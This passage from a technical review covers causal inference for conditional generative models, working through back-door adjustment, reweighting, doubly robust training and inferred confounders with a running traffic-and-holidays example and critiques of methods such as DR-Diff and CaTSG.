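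Generators benefit less from such mixtures. An easy classification task has one rule that is right for both kinds of data, but no single distribution of traffic on hot days is right for both. If the city could randomise the temperature on 1% of days without marking them in the archive, the share of light traffic on hot days would fall only from 0.74 to about 0.738.

In many uses, such as forecasting or prescribing as before, c still depends on u, so the argument applies only to cases where the way c is assigned changes. The model can't recognise those cases, because a 5 chosen by a doctor and a 5 entered by an experimenter are the same input.

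How networks respond to unfamiliar inputs is the least settled of the four points. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best guess that ignores the input. The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals inside the network, so its constant terms dominate the output. The pattern had exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, and the tests covered classifiers and regressors, not generators.

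A generator may instead produce samples similar to those for nearby conditions. Tsakonas and colleagues argue that flow-matching networks learn smooth functions, so a small step outside the training conditions barely changes the velocity. The samples look plausible, so a user cannot tell from them that the condition is unfamiliar.

If the dose records cover only values from −3 to 3, these behaviours lead to different answers at c = 5:

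| Prediction or correct answer at c = 5 | Average fatigue |
|---|---|
| The network continues the learned line | 10 |
| The network repeats its answer for c = 3 | 6 |
| The network falls back on the overall average | 0 |
| Correct if doctors chose the dose as before | 10 |
| Correct if someone set the dose by hand | 5 |

The 6 is close to the truth for a dose set by hand only because the records stop at 3. If they stopped at 4, the same behaviour would give 8. Predicting the average would give the planner the right answer in the traffic example, where heat has no effect, but here it leaves out the drug's real effect. If premise 4 fails, the size and direction of the error change, but there is still no reason to expect the network to output 5.

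### Which knowledge carries over

A change in one part of a system can leave knowledge about the other parts intact. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) study when researchers can apply a causal effect found by experiment to a different population that they can only observe. They call this transportability and analyze it with a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations.

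Suppose that the planner knows p(x|do(c)) for one city and wants it for another. The answer depends on where the extra node points:

- If it points to c, only the way temperatures arise differs. The probability of light traffic when someone sets the temperature is still 0.5, although p(x|c) may have changed.
- If it points to u, the share of holidays may differ. The planner reweights the known results for holidays and workdays. With 30% holidays, the probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.
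- If it points to x, people may drive differently on the same kind of day, and the planner has to estimate the effect afresh from data on the new city.

A generator that had learned p(x|do(c)), unlike one that had learned p(x|c), would therefore be guaranteed to remain accurate when people changed how they assign c, as long as everything else stayed the same.

Data alone cannot show where the extra node belongs. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to use in New York, where language skills differ. These skills do not affect the outcome, but they reflect age, which may affect it. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers acquire the skills earlier, the average effect carries over unchanged. If the skills differ because the ages differ, the effect may need reweighting. When nobody has measured age, the same data fit both explanations.

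*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) extends the analysis to arbitrary selection diagrams, but someone still has to supply the diagram. The theory also assumes the distributions are known, so it can help when a model estimates the wrong quantity, but not when data are missing.

### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. The paper proves that if the agent decides optimally under a sufficiently large set of changes to the environment, its decisions determine the causal graph, and all the probabilities in it, for every variable that influences the payoff. This limits how far a neural network might cope with change by exploiting regularities that nobody has written down as causal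 assumptions.

The proof relies on finding points at which the best decision changes. Suppose a forecaster earns a point for correctly guessing whether traffic is light. An experimenter turns every day into a workday, which makes traffic light with probability 0.2, and also closes the road on a random share q of days, which guarantees light traffic. Light traffic then has probability q + (1 − q) × 0.2. An optimal forecaster who knows the rules switches from guessing "heavy" to guessing "light" when this probability reaches one half, at q = 0.375. An observer who sees only the guesses can work backwards from the switch to recover the 0.2. Richens and Everitt show that enough such experiments reveal the whole model.

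The result also holds approximately when the agent's expected payoff always stays within a small amount δ of the optimum. An observer can then recover the probabilities with an error that grows in proportion to δ, though weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

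- The agent copes with all "local" interventions, which set or transform a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and with random mixtures of them.
- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. Prediction fits this description, but most control problems do not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, for instance one in which a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

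The agent also knows which change has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that can cope without being told could also cope if told.

The requirement of robustness to all local interventions matters most for conditional generators. A traffic model that ignored the temperature and always gave light traffic a probability of 0.5 would be right at any temperature the planner set, but would contain no information about holidays. It would fail only if the share of holidays or people's driving habits changed. Richens and Everitt accept that robustness to fewer changes should reveal only part of the causal model.

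The result is expected to extend to agents whose decisions affect the environment, since excluding them mainly simplifies the proofs. The LessWrong forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* introduces a series that includes an argument for relaxing one of the main assumptions.

The agent has learned a causal model only in the sense that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The theorem does not show that the network stores anything resembling a graph. The conclusion is less surprising for a generator than for an agent that only makes decisions, because samples that are correct under every intervention show the causal effects directly.

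The theorem also does not imply that training on many examples will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. In the dose example, two processes with causal slopes of 1 and 2 produce the same records. A model trained only on those records will be wrong about hand-set doses for at least one of the processes, whatever its architecture. Choosing between the processes requires an experiment, a measurement of severity, or an assumption about how the doses were determined.

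## Correcting for a confounder that was recorded

If the city's archive also records which days were holidays, the planner can estimate p(x|do(c)) without an experiment by using back-door adjustment, p(x|do(c)) = Σ_u p(x|c,u) p(u). To make a generator sample from this distribution, engineers can average a model of p(x|c,u) over p(u), reweight the training examples, or combine the two.

### Averaging, reweighting and doing both

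To average, engineers train a network that takes both c and u as inputs. For each "hot" sample, they pick a random day from the whole archive, note whether it was a holiday, and use the network to generate traffic for a hot day of that kind. Half of the samples are then for hot holidays and half for hot workdays, so light traffic appears in 50% of them. The accuracy of this figure depends on how well the network has learned the traffic on hot workdays, which make up only 50 of every thousand days.

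Reweighting can leave u out of the network's inputs. Instead, each training example counts r(c,u) = p(c)/p(c|u) times in the loss. Half of all days are hot, compared with 90% of holidays and 10% of workdays. A hot holiday therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and a hot workday gets 0.5/0.1 = 5:

| Hot days per thousand | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted number with light traffic |
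|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 450 | 0.56 | 250 | 200 |
| Workdays | 50 | 5 | 250 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | | 500 | 250 |

A network given only the temperature now learns that traffic is light on half of all hot days. Multiplying the joint distribution p(u) p(c|u) p(x|c,u) by r replaces p(c|u) with p(c), which makes the temperature independent of the calendar.

Reweighting makes the estimates less reliable, because 50 days now carry half of the weight. The 500 hot days are equivalent to only about 180 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σr)²/Σr². The weights can be far more uneven when the condition is continuous. In the dose example, a very ill patient (u = 2) who received a dose of −1 gets a weight of about 50. The variance of the weights is infinite in this example, so a few unusual patients can dominate a sample of any size.

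A doubly robust estimator starts from the average and uses the weights to correct it. Let m(c,u) be a model's estimate of the probability of light traffic. For every day i in the archive, whatever its temperature, the estimator computes

m(c,u_i) + [1(c_i = c) / p(c|u_i)] × (x_i − m(c,u_i))

and then takes the average over all days. The indicator 1(c_i = c) is 1 if the day had the requested temperature and 0 if it did not, so the correction uses only days that show whether the model was right.

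Suppose the model is right about holidays but predicts light traffic on 50% of hot workdays instead of 20%. Averaging its predictions alone gives 0.65. A thousand days include 50 hot workdays, for which the model predicts 25 cases of light traffic and the archive has 10. Each of the 15 missing cases has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, so the correction lowers the estimate by 150/1,000, to 0.5. If instead the model is right and the weights are wrong, the differences between x and m average out to zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

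When the model and the weights are both wrong, the error in the estimate depends on the product of their errors. If the estimator used the same faulty model and a weight of 5 instead of 10 for hot workdays, the correction would remove only half of the excess and leave the estimate at 0.575.

### Averaging over images

Sampling from p(x|do(c)) is easy even if u is an image, because one can take u from a random training record. Calculating the density p(x|do(c)) of a particular x is much harder. *High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* (Israel, Grover and Van den Broeck, 2023) considers cases in which c, u and x are all high-dimensional. An average of p(x|c,u) over random values of u would then depend on a few draws, because almost none of the values would be compatible with the given x.

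Their solution is an extra network, an encoder q(u|x,c), that proposes plausible values of u. The following lower bound corrects for the fact that these proposals are not random draws from p(u):

log p(x|do(c)) ≥ E_q[log p(u) + log p(x|c,u) − log q(u|x,c)]

Israel and colleagues first train models of p(u) and p(x|c,u) and an encoder q, each separately. They then freeze the two models and adjust only the encoder to tighten the bound. Training all three together, as is normal for a variational autoencoder, can undo the correction for the confounder. The networks can learn to ignore u, and the bound then equals log p(x|c). The training pairs come from p(x|c), so no other conditional distribution scores higher on them on average, and joint training can therefore produce the confounded distribution.

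One test uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The confounder u is a picture of a digit, c is a picture of the next number, and x is the two pictures side by side. The training data therefore contain "34" but never "39", which violates positivity. The adjusted model still gave pairs of non-consecutive digits a higher likelihood than an ordinary conditional model did. Since training included no such pairs, the adjusted model must have extended the rule for joining two pictures to new pairs. This would be harder if x depended on u and c in a less regular way.

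The MNIST test has no exact answer to compare with, so the evidence for accuracy comes from simulated Gaussian data. With 15 dimensions, adjusting the encoder reduced the mean error in the log-density from 5.58 to 1.89. On data outside the training range, the error fell only from 11.74 to 7.51.

### Doubly robust training

Luedtke and Fukumizu (2025), in *DoubleGen*, apply the doubly robust formula to the training loss of a generator. They first train an outcome model, which is itself a conditional generator, and a propensity model, which estimates p(c|u). For each record, the outcome model produces a synthetic x̂_i, as if the record's condition had been c. If ℓ(x) is the loss on an example x, the final generator minimises the average of

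ℓ(x̂_i) + [1(c_i = c) / p(c|u_i)] × (ℓ(x_i) − ℓ(x̂_i))

The first term trains the generator on synthetic data. The second term uses the real outcomes of records that had condition c to correct errors in the synthetic ones. Luedtke and Fukumizu fit the auxiliary models on one half of the data and apply them to the other half, then swap the halves. The method works for any generator trained by minimising a loss, including diffusion models, flow matching and language models. Their bound on the generator's error contains the product of the squared errors of the two auxiliary models, which is zero if either model is correct.

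They tested the method by asking what celebrity photographs would look like if everyone smiled. Women make up 65% of the smiling faces in CelebA but 58% of all faces, so a model trained only on smiling faces produces too many women. The researchers adjusted for 31 recorded attributes. In some runs, they deliberately trained the auxiliary models to overrepresent dark hair. The table gives a distance between sets of faces, where lower is better and a model trained on smiling faces without adjustment scores 1.

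| Auxiliary models | Averaging | Reweighting | DoubleGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Outcome model wrong | 1.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Propensity model wrong | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Both wrong | 1.90 | 0.93 | 1.01 |

Averaging uses only the outcome model and reweighting uses only the propensity model, so each method has the same score in two rows. With good auxiliary models, DoubleGen was hardly better than the simpler methods. Its advantage is that it protects against one bad model. When both were bad, it did slightly worse than reweighting and no better than ignoring the confounding.

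Conditions with many possible values need a different way to find the weights, because dividing by an estimated p(c|u) is unstable when that density is close to zero. In *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fit the weights directly with a flexible function that covers all conditions at once. They prove a bound that again depends on the product of the two auxiliary models' errors. The function still approximates the same ratio of densities, so it cannot make up for patients who are missing from the records.

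### When weights change the target

Reweighting changed the traffic generator's output only because the calendar was not an input to the network, so the weights determined its mix of holidays and workdays.

In practice, the weights may correct less than they should in theory. Nam and colleagues wanted half of the faces generated for "blond" to be men. They had gender labels for 4,000 CelebA photographs and used a classifier to label the rest. They then resampled the training data so that every combination of hair colour and gender was equally common. A perfect generator trained on these data would have produced 50% men, but theirs produced 18.23%, up from 3.97% without resampling. The shortfall may be partly because the training set contains only about 1,400 blond men, and repeating their photographs adds no variety.

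Nam and colleagues therefore also filtered the output, rejecting some of the generated images to bring the rest closer to the desired mix. Filtering alone raised the share of men to 38.49%. Both steps together raised it to 47.11%, almost exactly the 47.15% that their classifier estimated for a truly balanced set. The first step also reduces the number of images the filter has to reject. To reach an even split, an ideal filter would have to discard about 92% of the images if it started with 4% men, but only about 64% if it started with 18%. Filtering is possible here because gender is usually visible in a photograph. It would not work for the traffic generator, because light traffic alone does not show whether a day was a holiday.

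If the network receives both c and u as inputs, the weights no longer change the best possible model of p(x|c,u). Every hot workday has the same weight, and counting all of them five times doesn't change their average. Engineers still have to average the model over p(u) to obtain p(x|do(c)). The weights matter only because real networks have limited capacity, data and training time. They make the network fit rare combinations of c and u better, but usually common ones worse.

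This compromise may be unnecessary for large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights on one class as low as 1/256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it faded as the networks learned to classify all the training images correctly, and for most weights it eventually disappeared. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, but its size then depended on both the weights and the strength of the penalty. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theoretical explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their results suggest that weights can still affect how well a network generalises when training stops after a finite number of steps.

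These findings do not carry over directly to a diffusion model conditioned only on c. A classifier can classify every training image correctly, but no network can predict the exact noise in every noisy image, so the weights can always affect what a diffusion model learns. Even an ideal diffusion model that had memorised its training set would reproduce each example in proportion to its weight.

In *DiffPO*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2024) use weights in a diffusion model whose inputs include a patient's treatment and recorded characteristics. Each patient's weight is one divided by the estimated probability of the treatment they received. They prove that small errors in these probabilities have no first-order effect on the solution, a property known as Neyman orthogonality. Sakurai and Yamanishi prove the same for more general weights. They show that the property holds because the prediction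 errors at the ideal solution average to zero for every combination of inputs, so changing a combination's weight does not change the solution.

On synthetic data, DiffPO had a distance of 0.125 between the predicted and true distributions of untreated outcomes for new patients, compared with 0.943 for the best of five earlier methods. None of the five was a diffusion model, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the weights.

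### Adjusting an existing model

Weighted training normally starts from scratch for every new target distribution. Sakurai and Yamanishi's method, DR-Diff, instead fine-tunes a diffusion model that already takes a label c and recorded attributes u as inputs. DR-Diff trains the network to predict a pseudo-target in place of the noise ε:

ε̃ = ε_base + η r(c,u) (ε − ε_base)

Here ε_base is the existing model's prediction and η is a step size. Like a doubly robust estimator, the pseudo-target consists of a model's prediction and a weighted correction.

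Suppose the ideal prediction for some input is ε*, so the existing model is off by e = ε* − ε_base. Perfect training on the pseudo-target would move the prediction by ηr e and leave an error of (1 − ηr) e. The remaining error is smaller than e only if ηr lies between 0 and 2. Sakurai and Yamanishi prove that fine-tuning cannot increase the average error under the target distribution if η times the largest weight is less than 2.

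They use η = 1 and clip all weights at 1.9 to meet this condition. Without clipping, the error for a hot workday with a weight of 5 would become −4e, and the squared error would be sixteen times as large as before. With clipping, the error is −0.9e, so the squared error falls by only 19% and the prediction is off in the opposite direction. For a hot holiday, with a weight of 0.56, the squared error falls by 80%. By this formula, the method improves predictions least for the rare combinations it is meant to help. A step size of 0.2 without clipping would reverse this, removing the whole error for hot workdays and 21% of the squared error for hot holidays.

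In theory, setting every weight to 1 would work even better, because the pseudo-target would then be the actual noise and perfect training would remove the error everywhere. The argument for DR-Diff's weights therefore depends on training being imperfect. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient of DR-Diff's loss equals that of the weighted loss, so a short run initially emphasizes rare combinations more.

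Sakurai and Yamanishi call the method "pseudo-doubly robust". Wrong weights do no harm if the existing model is perfect. If the model is wrong, correct weights give only the direction of the correction, whereas in an ordinary doubly robust estimator they would fully fix the average.

The researchers tested DR-Diff on two kinds of synthetic data, with 5,000 examples in each dataset. In Causal Cluster, the label selects one of three centres in a plane, and an attribute shifts the points around it. In Swiss Roll, the label and attributes determine a position on a spiral sheet, which a random projection then places in ten dimensions. The models had to generate data for combinations that were extremely rare in training. The table shows the median distance from the true distribution:

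| Model | Causal Cluster | Swiss Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.734 | 4.785 |
| Classifier-free guidance (ω = 2) | 1.555 | 4.080 |
| Weighted training from scratch | 0.698 | 3.770 |
| DR-Diff | 0.719 | 3.661 |

On Causal Cluster, neither weighted method clearly improved on the base model. The differences were small compared with the variation between runs, as the middle half of the base model's results ranged from 0.632 to 0.897. Guidance more than doubled the error. Sakurai and Yamanishi explain that it pulled samples towards regions where the training data were dense, which fits the exaggerated correlations found in image generators.

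On Swiss Roll, the base model did poorly, and all three alternatives, including guidance, improved on it. DR-Diff reduced the error by 23% and was about as good as weighted training. DR-Diff needed 40 more passes through the data, whereas training from scratch took 100 to 200 passes on these datasets.

To test whether accurate weights mattered, Sakurai and Yamanishi replaced them with random numbers between 0 and 1.9. On Swiss Roll, the median error still fell by about 8%, from 4.570 for the base model in that experiment to 4.225. Accurate weights seem to account for most of DR-Diff's improvement there, and further training for the rest. A run with all weights equal to 1 would have been a cleaner comparison, since random weights also disturb the training. On Causal Cluster, random weights made almost no difference.

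The results on real data were mixed. Sakurai and Yamanishi took examples that a classifier had misclassified and used DR-Diff to generate new ones with the same attributes, half with the original label and half with the opposite one. They then continued training the classifier with the new examples.

One classifier predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. Among graduates who had failed, it predicted a pass for 90% of white graduates and 38% of non-white graduates, a gap of 51 percentage points. DR-Diff reduced the gap to 44 points. Duplicating the misclassified examples reduced it to 31 points, and a standard reweighting method reduced it to 15, but reweighting did so by predicting a pass for almost everyone, including 99% of the non-white graduates who had failed. DR-Diff reduced overall accuracy the least, from 91.1% to 90.7%.

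A second classifier detected toxic online comments. The gap in false alarms between harmless comments that mentioned Black people and those that did not fell from 8.2 to 4.6 points. However, the classifier caught fewer of the toxic comments that mentioned Black people, 40.3% instead of 46.5%. For comments mentioning men, the gap in false alarms rose slightly, from 1.4 to 1.7 points. These figures all come from single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

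### Starting from observed samples

Dance and colleagues start flow matching from real examples that have condition c, rather than from noise. They learn a "deconfounding flow" that changes the distribution of these examples from p(x|c) to p(x|do(c)). Of a hundred hot days in the traffic records, 74 have light traffic and the target is 50, so only 24 would need to change.

The starting point matters because a continuous flow cannot split one connected cloud of noise into separate clusters, and a flow that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor cannot turn Gaussian noise into data with many more extreme values. Observed examples already have the right clusters and extremes if positivity holds. They are also close to the target when confounding is weak, so the flow has less to learn.

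Training also requires examples from p(x|do(c)), which nobody has observed. Dance and colleagues estimate these examples' contribution to the loss with a doubly robust formula, plus a correction for estimating the starting distribution from data. The estimate converges to the right value if either the outcome model or the propensity model does, provided the other's error stays bounded.

The first test of the method used 20,000 coloured images of the digits 1 and 6. The colour ranged from red to blue and influenced which digit appeared. With the strongest confounding, the probability of a 6 rose from about 8% at one end of the colour scale to 92% at the other. The deconfounding flow brought the colours of each digit close to their distribution in the whole dataset and left the shapes largely intact. It was more accurate than an equivalent flow from noise at every strength of confounding, and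 its relative advantage was largest when confounding was weak.

They then rebalanced hair colour between the sexes in CelebA. For one sex, a flow from noise ended at a distance of 0.149 from the target distribution, while the best deconfounding flow, which started from the observed photographs, reached 0.035. Those photographs were already within 0.059 of the target, so most of the advantage over the flow from noise came from starting with real photographs. The fall from 0.059 to 0.035 is the better measure of how much confounding the method removed. For the other sex, the distance fell from 0.066 to 0.032.

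A benchmark with simpler outcomes, which fell into separate ranges, gives clearer evidence for the argument about clusters. The deconfounding flow had an error of 0.04, and DoubleGen had an error of 0.07. Both methods used flow matching and doubly robust estimation, so the starting point is a plausible reason for the difference.

The method needs training examples with the requested condition, so it cannot be used for a condition that never occurred in training. Dance and colleagues developed it for conditions with a limited number of discrete values. They also warn that the flow may remain hard to learn when some conditions are very rare at some values of the confounder.

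### What the recorded data must contain

These methods assume that the recorded variables account for all the confounding. Checks against observational data cannot confirm this, because a generator can keep passing them while its predictions about interventions change, as Chen and colleagues show.

Positivity is easier to check, at least when u has few values. In the city where no workday had ever been hot, reweighting would leave the generator's share of light traffic at 80%. Averaging would require the network to extrapolate to hot workdays, and the result could be anything from 40% to 90%. A doubly robust estimator would have no data from hot workdays to correct that prediction. Very rare combinations also cause problems, which is why the error bound for DoubleGen requires p(c|u) to stay above a fixed minimum.

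Recording more variables makes hidden confounding less likely, but it also makes positivity harder to satisfy. If each of the 31 attributes in the smiling experiment is either present or absent, there are more than two billion possible combinations, but the training set has only 162,770 photographs. Most combinations never occur in the training set, so the auxiliary models have to generalise from similar faces.

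Adding variables can also be a mistake, because adjusting for a consequence of c removes part of the effect the planner wants to know. Imagine a second city where nothing confounds temperature and traffic, but heat makes schools close early, on 50% of hot days compared with 10% of cool days. Hot and cool days are equally common. Traffic is light on 80% of days with an early closure and 20% of other days. The probability of light traffic is then 0.5 if the temperature is set to hot and 0.26 if it is set to cool. If the planner treated early closures as a confounder, the formula would use their overall share, 30%, at both temperatures. Both probabilities would be 0.38, and the estimated effect of heat would disappear.

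Engineers again need knowledge from outside the data to tell whether u is a cause or a consequence of c. To estimate how celebrities would look if everyone smiled, it is reasonable to adjust for lipstick but not for raised cheeks, because smiling raises the cheeks. Adjusting for raised cheeks would mean trying to make flat cheeks as common among smiling faces as they are in the whole population.

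## Inferring a confounder that was not recorded

If the city's archive contains only temperatures and traffic, the planner cannot adjust for the calendar directly. But holidays affect both, so the records may contain clues about which days were holidays. The planner could try to infer u from these clues with a latent variable model, then apply back-door adjustment using the inferred u.

### How CaTSG works

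Xia and colleagues, whose paper supplied the traffic example, proposed a diffusion model of this kind in September 2025 and have revised the paper since. Their model, CaTSG, generates time series. It assumes that the confounder, which they call the environment, takes one of K unknown values, with K set to 4 or 8 depending on the dataset. The model has three parts:

- A bank of K embeddings, each of which is a list of learned numbers that stands for one environment.
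- An assignment network, which takes a series x and its condition c and gives each embedding e_k a weight w_k. The weights sum to 1.
- A denoising network, which predicts the noise once for each embedding, as ε_θ(x_t, t, c, e_k), and once without the condition or any embedding.

Training combines three losses. The first is the usual noise-prediction error, applied to the weighted sum of the predictions:

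‖ε − Σ_k w_k ε_θ(x_t, t, c, e_k)‖²

The second loss trains the assignment network to give two altered copies of each example the same assignment. The network could do this by putting every example in one environment. To prevent that, the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm adjusts the target assignments so that every embedding gets an equal share of each batch. The third loss keeps the embeddings different from one another.

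During sampling, the assignment network recomputes the weights at every step from the current noisy sample x_t and the condition. The noise estimate is

(1 + ω) Σ_k w_k ε_θ(x_t, t, c, e_k) − ω ε_θ(x_t, t)

This is classifier-free guidance with a weighted sum in place of the conditional prediction. Xia and colleagues intend the samples to follow p(x|do(c)), but whether the samples do depends on the weights.

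### The weights in the interventional score

Adding noise to p(x|do(c)) gives the mixture Σ_u p_t(x_t|c,u) p(u). Differentiating its logarithm gives the interventional score:

∇ log p_t(x_t|do(c)) = Σ_u π(u) ∇ log p_t(x_t|c,u)

where π(u) is proportional to p_t(x_t|c,u) p(u). The observational score has p(u|c) in place of p(u), which makes its weights the ordinary posterior p(u|x_t,c). In the traffic example, the weights on "holiday" for a hot day are:

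| State of the sample | Interventional weight | Observational weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Light traffic | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| Heavy traffic | 0.2 | 0.69 |

In the latest version of the paper, the appendix derives the interventional weights correctly but labels them p(e|x,c), where e is the environment. By Bayes' rule, that posterior contains p(e|c) where the interventional weights have p(e). These are equal only if the environment is independent of the condition, and then there is no confounding to remove.

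This error affects the method as well as the notation, because Xia and colleagues use the assignment network to estimate p(e|x,c) and train it on observational pairs. If it learned this posterior perfectly and the denoising network learned every component perfectly, the weighted sum would be the observational score, and without guidance CaTSG would produce light traffic in 74% of its hot-day samples. The noise-prediction loss does not correct this, because over observational pairs the best noise prediction from x_t and c is the observational one, however the model divides it among embeddings.

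The real model differs from this ideal because the assignment network receives clean series in training and noisy ones in sampling. The model's samples may therefore not follow p(x|c) exactly, but the mismatch would not replace p(u|c) with p(u). In training, the weights can also carry information from the clean series that the noise has hidden from the denoising network. Embeddings can then lower the loss by representing anything that helps to remove noise, such as a road accident, even if it is unrelated to the temperature.

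The balancing step does not supply the missing correction either, because it equalises the embeddings' shares across a whole batch, not within each condition. In the traffic example, half of all days are holidays, so a perfect assignment is already balanced, yet 90% of the hot days still belong to "holiday". If only 30% of days were holidays, an equal split between two embeddings would put some workdays in the holiday group. Sampling uses the network's unbalanced weights, and on both real datasets Xia and colleagues dropped the second loss after 50 warm-up steps.

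If the embeddings did match the confounder, the sampler could correct for it by averaging over the embeddings, as it would over a recorded confounder. For each sample, it would draw one embedding from the distribution across the whole archive and use that embedding at every step.

CaTSG also generates counterfactuals, and the ordinary posterior is the right starting point for these. A recorded hot day with light traffic was a holiday with probability 0.97, and that probability still holds when the planner asks about cooler weather on the same day. CaTSG computes the weights from the recorded series, changes the condition and keeps the weights fixed while it generates a new series. Keeping them fixed is an approximation, because the exact weights would change as the new series took shape. It works best when the recorded series clearly belongs to one environment.

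### What the experiments tested

Xia and colleagues tested CaTSG on two simulated datasets and two real ones. The simulations, Harmonic-VM and Harmonic-VP, follow a weight on a spring. The model generates its acceleration from its position and velocity, while physical properties such as the changing mass stay hidden. The real datasets are particle pollution in Beijing, generated from the weather, and traffic on a Minnesota motorway, generated from the weather and a holiday indicator. Each test set came mainly or entirely from environments unlike those in training:

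| Dataset | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic-VM | Mostly slow growth in mass | Mostly fast growth in mass |
| Harmonic-VP | Mostly small changes in mass, damping and stiffness | Mostly large changes |
| Air Quality | Eight monitoring stations | Two other stations, farther out |
| Traffic | Temperatures below 12 °C | Temperatures above 22 °C |

CaTSG was compared with five other generators on four measures of distance between generated and real data, and it had the best score in 14 of 16 comparisons. In 12 of those 14, its 95% confidence interval did not overlap the runner-up's. For the diffusion models, the intervals include variation from repeated sampling but not from repeated training.

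The test sets contain ordinary recordings from other environments, in which nobody set the condition independently of its causes, so they are not draws from p(x|do(c)). In the traffic example, a comparable test would train on the full archive and test on workdays alone. Traffic is light on 20% of hot workdays, compared with 50% under p(x|do(c)) and 74% under p(x|c). Removing the confounding would improve the score, but so would anything else that lowered the model's share of light traffic. The results are evidence that CaTSG performs well in new environments, but they don't show whether it samples from the interventional distribution.

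The simulations are also a weak test of confounding, because the condition includes the whole velocity series. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, so a model can compute it from the condition without the mass. Confounding does no harm when u makes no difference to x at a given c, and that is nearly the case here. The real traffic data do not reproduce the paper's motivating example either, because the holiday indicator is part of the condition and the temperature is used only to split the data.

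The other generators also differed from CaTSG in architecture and apparently in sampler. The paper's speed comparison lists 20 steps of a standard diffusion sampler for both versions of TimeWeaver, the strongest competitor overall, while CaTSG took 20 steps with a faster solver. The difference in sampler could matter a good deal, since CaTSG's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the real data on Harmonic-VM was 0.244 with 5 steps and 0.017 with 20, compared with 0.208 for the better TimeWeaver version.

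The ablations, in which Xia and colleagues disabled one part of CaTSG at a time, are more informative. This table gives the KL divergence for counterfactual series, where lower is better:

| Version of CaTSG | Harmonic-VM | Harmonic-VP |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.210 | 0.660 |
| Random assignments | 0.691 | 2.243 |
| No loss for consistent assignments | 0.816 | 2.144 |
| Embeddings not trained | 0.760 | 2.490 |

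A second measure showed much smaller differences on Harmonic-VP, from 0.256 for the full model to 0.275 for the worst version. Removing the embeddings altogether also made ordinary generation worse on Harmonic-VM and Traffic. The learned assignments clearly contain useful information, and on Harmonic-VM their average shifted between the training and test sets, as expected if they tracked the environment. But a model can benefit from this information while still using the observational weights.

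### Different explanations for the same records

Correct weights would not be enough if the model inferred the wrong confounder or the wrong effect of the right one. Consider three explanations of the city's archive. All of them keep the original calendar and temperatures, but they differ in how often traffic is light:

| | Heat has no effect | The calendar has no effect | Heat makes traffic heavier |
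|---|---|---|---|
| Hot holidays | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Hot workdays | 20% | 74% | 2% |
| Cool holidays | 80% | 26% | 98% |
| Cool workdays | 20% | 26% | 18% |
| All days, if set to hot | 50% | 74% | 42% |
| All days, if set to cool | 50% | 26% | 58% |

Each explanation gives light traffic on 74% of recorded hot days and 26% of recorded cool days. A latent variable model trained on these records could learn any of these explanations, and more records would not narrow them down. Which one it learned would depend on its starting values, its architecture and the extra terms in its loss.

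Chen and colleagues show this happening in image generation. Their model, CAUVADE, also represents the hidden confounder as a cluster with a limited number of values, K. They prove that, under continuity assumptions, such a model can approximate both the observational and interventional distributions of images as closely as desired, so restricting the confounder to K values is not the main obstacle if K is large enough.

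They trained CAUVADE on pictures of the digits 0 and 1 with green or blue backgrounds, where a hidden variable influenced both digit and colour. Between runs they changed only the weight on a term that rewards uncertainty about an image's cluster. With the digit set to 1, the correct probability of a blue background was 0.60, and the four runs gave 0.61, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.83. With the digit set to 0, the correct probability was 0.40, and the runs gave 0.57, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.72. The typical error in the observed frequencies of digit and colour ranged from 0.007 to 0.052 across the weights they tried. The largest error is big enough that a worse fit may account for some of the spread in the estimated probabilities. Their theory covers small changes in the weight. Under its assumptions, the interventional distribution moves in proportion to the change, while the training loss rises only with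 the square of the change.

Training runs can agree on a wrong answer. An earlier causal model, ANCM, gave 0.58 for the digit 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 across five random starts, but the correct answer was 0.40.

### Using several conditions at once

Records of several conditions contain more information about a common cause than records of one. In *Multiple Causes* (2019), the conditions are the foods in a person's diet and the outcome is body fat. Lifestyle influences both, and it also makes the foods correlated with each other. Yixin Wang and David Blei had built a method on this idea, the deconfounder, in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018). It has three steps:

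1. Fit a factor model to the conditions c₁, …, c_m, without using the outcome x. In this model, a hidden variable z accounts for all the correlations between the conditions. Check the model on conditions held out from the fit.
2. Infer z for each record.
3. Estimate the effect of the conditions on x, adjusting for z as if someone had recorded it.

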